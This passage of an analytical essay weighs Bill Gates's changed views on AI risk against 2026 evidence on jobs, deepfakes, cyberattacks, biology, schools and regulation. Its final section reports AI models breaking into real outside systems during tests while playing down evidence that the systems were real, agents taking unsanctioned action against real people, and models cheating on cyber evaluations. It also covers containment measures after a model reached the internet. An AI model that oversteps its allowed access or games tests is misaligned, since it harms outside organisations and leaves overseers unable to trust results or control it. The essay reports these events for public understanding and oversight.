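The ideas behind these reasons were all available in 2023. Marcus and Baragona had already argued that AI's effect on work would be different, and Gates had worried about superintelligence in 2015. He seems to have changed his mind because of how good the systems became and how little the industry slowed down in response.

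### What changed and what did not

| | July 2023 | August to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Past analogies | The best reason to think that people can manage AI's risks | Misleading as a guide to AI's effects |
| Jobs | A change smaller than the Industrial Revolution; retraining for some workers | Many jobs will disappear for good; retraining, new taxes and jobs reserved for humans |
| Slowing down | Against a pause | Would probably support a credible global plan, but does not expect one |
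| Loss of control | A question for the longer term | Perhaps no longer distant |
| Global body | One modelled on the IAEA, for cyber weapons | One that draws on nuclear, aviation and ozone agreements, for AI's cross-border risks |

Gates's position on slowing down has changed less than it seems. In 2023 he doubted that everyone would stop, and he still does. He now blames geopolitical and economic incentives, and told GeekWire that most people in the industry say they might slow down if everybody else did. But he would now welcome a slowdown if someone could make it work. Downes (2026), in *The turbulent AI era is here*, calls even this "just an offhand comment" in an essay mostly about other things.

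Gates no longer treats the past as evidence that things will probably turn out well, but he still looks to it for institutions that governments could copy. He uses nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer as models for a global body. The case against relying on history for reassurance does not rule out using it this way.

### What he now proposes

Gates asks for much more from governments than he did in 2023. He wants national bodies that can coordinate policy across departments, because a labour ministry may understand jobs but not the safety of AI models. He compares the task with the reorganisation of the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but says that reorganisation served only national security, while AI would affect many more government functions.

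He also proposes a category of work called "Human Reserved", which machines could do but society keeps for people. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) explains that some of this protection would be permanent and some would last only long enough to help workers who cannot realistically change careers, such as older factory workers. Gates has discussed with the chatbot Claude how to reserve up to 40% of work for humans, including through shorter working days and earlier retirement. He admits he does not know who should choose the jobs, or how governments would stop companies from using robots anyway.

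He would pay for retraining and a stronger safety net by taxing robots and AI tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI companies use to measure and bill for usage. American employers pay payroll taxes on wages but can usually deduct the cost of a robot at once, so the tax system encourages them to automate. He accepts that the new taxes would be economically inefficient but thinks a society made richer by AI could afford the inefficiency. Representative Greg Casar had already proposed a bill to tax AI tokens in August 2026, according to a New York Times piece carried in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*.

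Gates wants mandatory monitoring of any model that can design new molecules, including free models, to guard against biological weapons. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing before release but cannot require it. Gates told GeekWire that the arrangement "seems so empty to me", because he could not see what the threshold was or what would happen when a model crossed it.

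He turned these ideas into requests for legislation in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, published on 4 December 2026. He tells the incoming members that comparing AI with personal computers and the internet is "totally misleading", and lists seven steps for their first 100 days, starting in January.

Several of the steps would restrict AI companies. According to *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026), companies would have to share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models, and regulators would have the power to enforce restrictions. Companies could not release sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards, which could rule out open-weight versions. Since developers in many countries release open-weight models, an American ban would have limited effect on its own. Gates also asks for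 cooperation with China on cyber and biological risks.

*Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) lists his remaining requests, including reports of serious incidents, a single office to direct AI policy, age checks for AI companions, and better defences against cyber and biological attacks. Gates also wants lawmakers to use AI in their own work and fund trials of it in public services, so he is still enthusiastic about the technology. But he now supports some measures that the pause letter's signatories requested and that he left out in 2023, including stronger regulatory powers.

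On jobs, Gates again turns to history, this time for examples of what governments can do. He cites federal job programmes during the Great Depression, the G.I. Bill that educated veterans after the Second World War, and spending during the COVID pandemic (Marsano, 2026, *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*). Those programmes responded to crises that had already begun. Gates wants Congress to act sooner, because he thinks it will be too late once jobs are much more affected.

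### Objections to his new plan

Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thinks Gates is wrong to focus on protecting jobs. He argues that people want a secure and meaningful life, and that they want jobs because most of them have no other way to get that life. Gates values work for its dignity and social contact as well as its income. But if people could get all three elsewhere, reserving jobs for them that machines do better would be an expensive way to provide these benefits.

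Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Hutchinson that Gates has "the diagnosis right, but the prescription wrong, at least in some places". He thinks it makes sense to tax robots that replace workers but not to tax tokens, because he says a token tax measures how much work the AI does rather than how many people it displaces. He compares taxing tokens to taxing the keystrokes on a typewriter.

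This criticism is convincing. A researcher might use millions of tokens to look for a new drug without replacing anyone, while a company might need far fewer to replace its call centre staff. Gates says the tax should spare purely beneficial uses such as medicine and education, but tax officials would then have to judge what each customer was using AI for.

Etzioni also fears that the tax would push American customers to Chinese models. Congress could reduce this problem by taxing tokens from foreign models too. It would have more trouble taxing companies that run a downloaded model on their own computers, because no seller counts the tokens.

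Etzioni also disagrees with Gates about new agencies. Gates writes that "we do not have the luxury of moving slowly", yet he expects the institutions he wants to take years to build. Etzioni would instead have existing American agencies adopt better policies. That would be faster, although each department would still see only part of AI's effects. The single office in Gates's December letter could be a workable compromise if it directed existing agencies rather than replacing them. Etzioni shares Gates's sense of urgency. Etzioni thinks there is still time to act, but that "it may well be too late three years from now".

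## What has happened to these risks since 2023

Gates's 2023 argument depends on the predictions that defenders using AI will keep up with attackers and that people and institutions will adapt before the damage becomes too great. People can now check these predictions. Managing loss of control, a risk he set aside, would also require people to notice and correct AI systems that pursue the wrong aims.

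### Does defence keep pace with attack?

**Deepfakes.** Gates expected people to grow warier of fakes and software to help detect them. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and found that people judged correctly only about 55% of the time. The margin of error included 50%, the score expected from guessing. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online. The detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on older academic tests.

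These results count against Gates, but they come from people and programs judging a clip in isolation. A parent who gets a ransom call can phone the child, and a voter can wait to see whether a newspaper confirms a video. Neither study measures how often people take such precautions.

Political ads made with AI became more common during the 2026 US midterm campaigns. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, as reported in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. The count reached 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By October, it had risen to 220 ads and $137 million, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, while others made deepfakes,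 including one of a Texas Senate candidate delivering an invented monologue.

The share of the ads carrying a notice that AI had helped to make them fell from 48% in May to less than 30% by October. The true share is probably even lower, because the researchers find some of these ads by searching for the notices.

Gates had asked for laws on how makers must label deepfakes. By June 2026, more than 30 states had some law on AI in political advertising, usually one that requires a label, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). But there is no federal requirement, and states are only starting to enforce their own. OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, describes a test case in which state officials are investigating Jonathan Lockwood, a congressional candidate, over videos he posted during a Republican primary. He had already lost the primary when OPB reported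 on the inquiry, so any penalty will come too late to affect that vote.

The Wesleyan figures show how common AI ads have become, but not whether the ads changed anyone's vote. They are also not enough to judge Gates's hardest case, a convincing fake released on the morning of an election.

**Cyberattacks.** The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI's ability to attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

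Two OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy test network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

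The test probably overstates what a criminal could do today. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The test is still strong evidence that AI models' ability to attack networks has grown faster than the people who measure it expected.

Defenders have also gained a great deal. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published software flaws by 13 November 2026, according to the German site KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A separate count found 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. Much of this increase is good news, because software owners can fix flaws that have been published.

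VulnCheck also finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of flaws. Since the number of flaws has doubled, a steady share means that about twice as many are exploited. Estimates of the rise differ. Google found that exploitation had grown by almost 100%, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. The US government's list of flaws with confirmed attacks grew by only 37%, while published flaws rose by 105%, as Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. None of the three counts includes undetected attacks.

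Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Mythos to find flaws in important software before criminals do. The project is very close to what Gates recommended in 2023. Anthropic also reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, many of whom are volunteers, and lists its findings in a public ledger.

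VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reviews that ledger harshly. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings, 217 of which Anthropic had marked as fixed. Since early September it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a related Anthropic scanner and confirmed six, all of low severity.

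The figure of 217 is too pessimistic, though, because Anthropic had yet to check or report most of the findings. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) says it had told maintainers about 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 repairs, or about 12%. The ledger also omits repairs that companies such as Microsoft make to their own software, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. But even by the better figure, most of the reported flaws remain open.

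This matters because the defenders' head start is short. In July AISI found that the leading open-weight models were as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so attackers soon get roughly what the defenders had. In response, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to maintainers, instead of 90, from January 2027. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the 90-day limit was based on the assumption that nobody else would find the same flaw for months, and that Anthropic no longer believes this.

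Until the autumn, the feared wave of attacks had not come. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders for a while, but attacks had not risen to match the record number of repairs. By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

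The details of that warning give Gates's argument some support. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the attacks were easy to detect for now, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them, as Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The old defences still work, but organisations that neglect them have less time before an attacker finds the weakness. This is bad for a small hospital or a town council, which may have neglected them for years because it lacked the staff.

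**Biology.** The best measured evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They attempted a series of standard laboratory tasks over eight weeks. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series, against about 7% of the internet-only group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though this could have been chance.

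The trial suggests that practical skill was still a barrier in mid-2025. It was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and it provides little evidence about people who already have training. The models it tested are also more than a year old, and Gates believes AI crossed the biological threshold after the trial ended.

Safeguards for specialised biological models have limits too. In October 2026, AISI found that removing dangerous material from an open-weight model's training data works, but that people may be able to undo the effect by training the model further.

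### Do people and institutions adapt in time?

**Jobs.** In 2023 Gates expected AI mainly to make people faster at their work over the next few years. The United States now has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The gap comes from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

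The report rightly names AI only as a possible cause, because a trend line cannot separate AI's effect from those of higher interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic. The decline also started only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few employers could have replaced anyone with it.

Research on young workers gives more direct evidence of whether AI is reducing employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The gap remained when the researchers compared workers within the same company, so struggling companies alone don't explain it. Something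 else that particularly affects junior office work still might, and the data stop in mid-2025.

If AI is responsible, Gates's 2023 remedy of retraining does not suit the damage very well, because employers can retrain their own staff but have no reason to retrain graduates they never hired.

**Schools.** Three randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 gave three different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used Google's own Gemini model raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils in Sierra Leone typically gain in a year. Stronger pupils gained most, which is the widening gap that Gates had warned about.

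*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 Tennessee middle schools that used Khan Academy's online lessons. Pupils made small gains, but these were about the same with or without the AI tutor because pupils seldom opened it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course at an American university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

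The most likely explanation for the difference is how people used the tutors, though the trials also differ in country, age and subject. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found the same pattern. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or set practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use always helped. Only 52 of the papers could test cause and effect. Gates's calculator comparison looks reasonable on this evidence because teachers' decisions matter a great deal, but schools have very little evidence to guide those decisions.

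**Invented facts and bias.** Gates was right that hallucination is partly a fault of training, since *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that standard tests reward a model for guessing when it should admit it does not know. He was too optimistic in expecting developers to largely solve the problem by 2025. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) found that models which had learned to avoid openly racist statements still matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

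Governments have regulated AI faster than they regulated cars. The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Nobody yet knows how well these powers work in practice.

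The American system of testing AI models before release is officially voluntary, but the government has put heavy pressure on companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern sales abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the result a de facto licensing system. This power may be stronger than anything Gates asked for in 2023, but the government has not published clear rules for it, so companies cannot know in advance what it will accept.

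No country has to open its AI laboratories to an international inspectorate like the IAEA. The closest equivalent is a network of government institutes that meet to agree on how to measure AI. According to AISI, members discussed best practice and open questions in testing at the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The network cannot demand access to anything, though agreed measurements would be useful to an inspectorate.

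### Can people catch and correct AI's own errors?

In July 2023, loss of control was a question about the future. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means. Nobody had asked the models to attack real organisations.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents it had disclosed in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned despite the false instructions, because the models had played down evidence that the systems were real and recklessly continued the task. It found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

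A fifth case happened at AISI, which tests AI for such dangers. AISI says that during a routine evaluation, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The word "sustained" suggests that nobody stopped them immediately. AISI has since changed the security of its tests and says there is more to do.

These are the small, visible failures that a defender of Gates would hope for. The models did not conceal their actions, investigators could work out what had gone wrong, and the testers changed their methods.

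But several organisations had similar failures within a few months, including those best equipped to prevent them. The models' behaviour is not obviously improving, either. In September AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out one kind of unsanctioned attack more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Two months earlier, AISI had found cheating in all its tests of cyber ability. Simulations cannot show how often a model would carry out such attacks in ordinary use, but cheating makes every test result harder to trust, including the reassuring ones.

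Anthropic's finding about concealment is the most important one for the dispute, but also the least certain, because investigators can study only the incidents that somebody discovered. They would miss any case in which a model hid its actions successfully. The evidence therefore shows that people can correct errors that a system makes openly, but not whether they could correct ones it conceals.

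OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains such models without a live internet connection and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a written, evidence-backed argument that a model is safe, and a review before the model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

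In 2023 Gates asked who could stop. OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company can stop to repair a specific fault, even with competitors close behind. But the pause lasted eleven days and no rival had to join it, so it was far smaller than the one the 2023 letter proposed.
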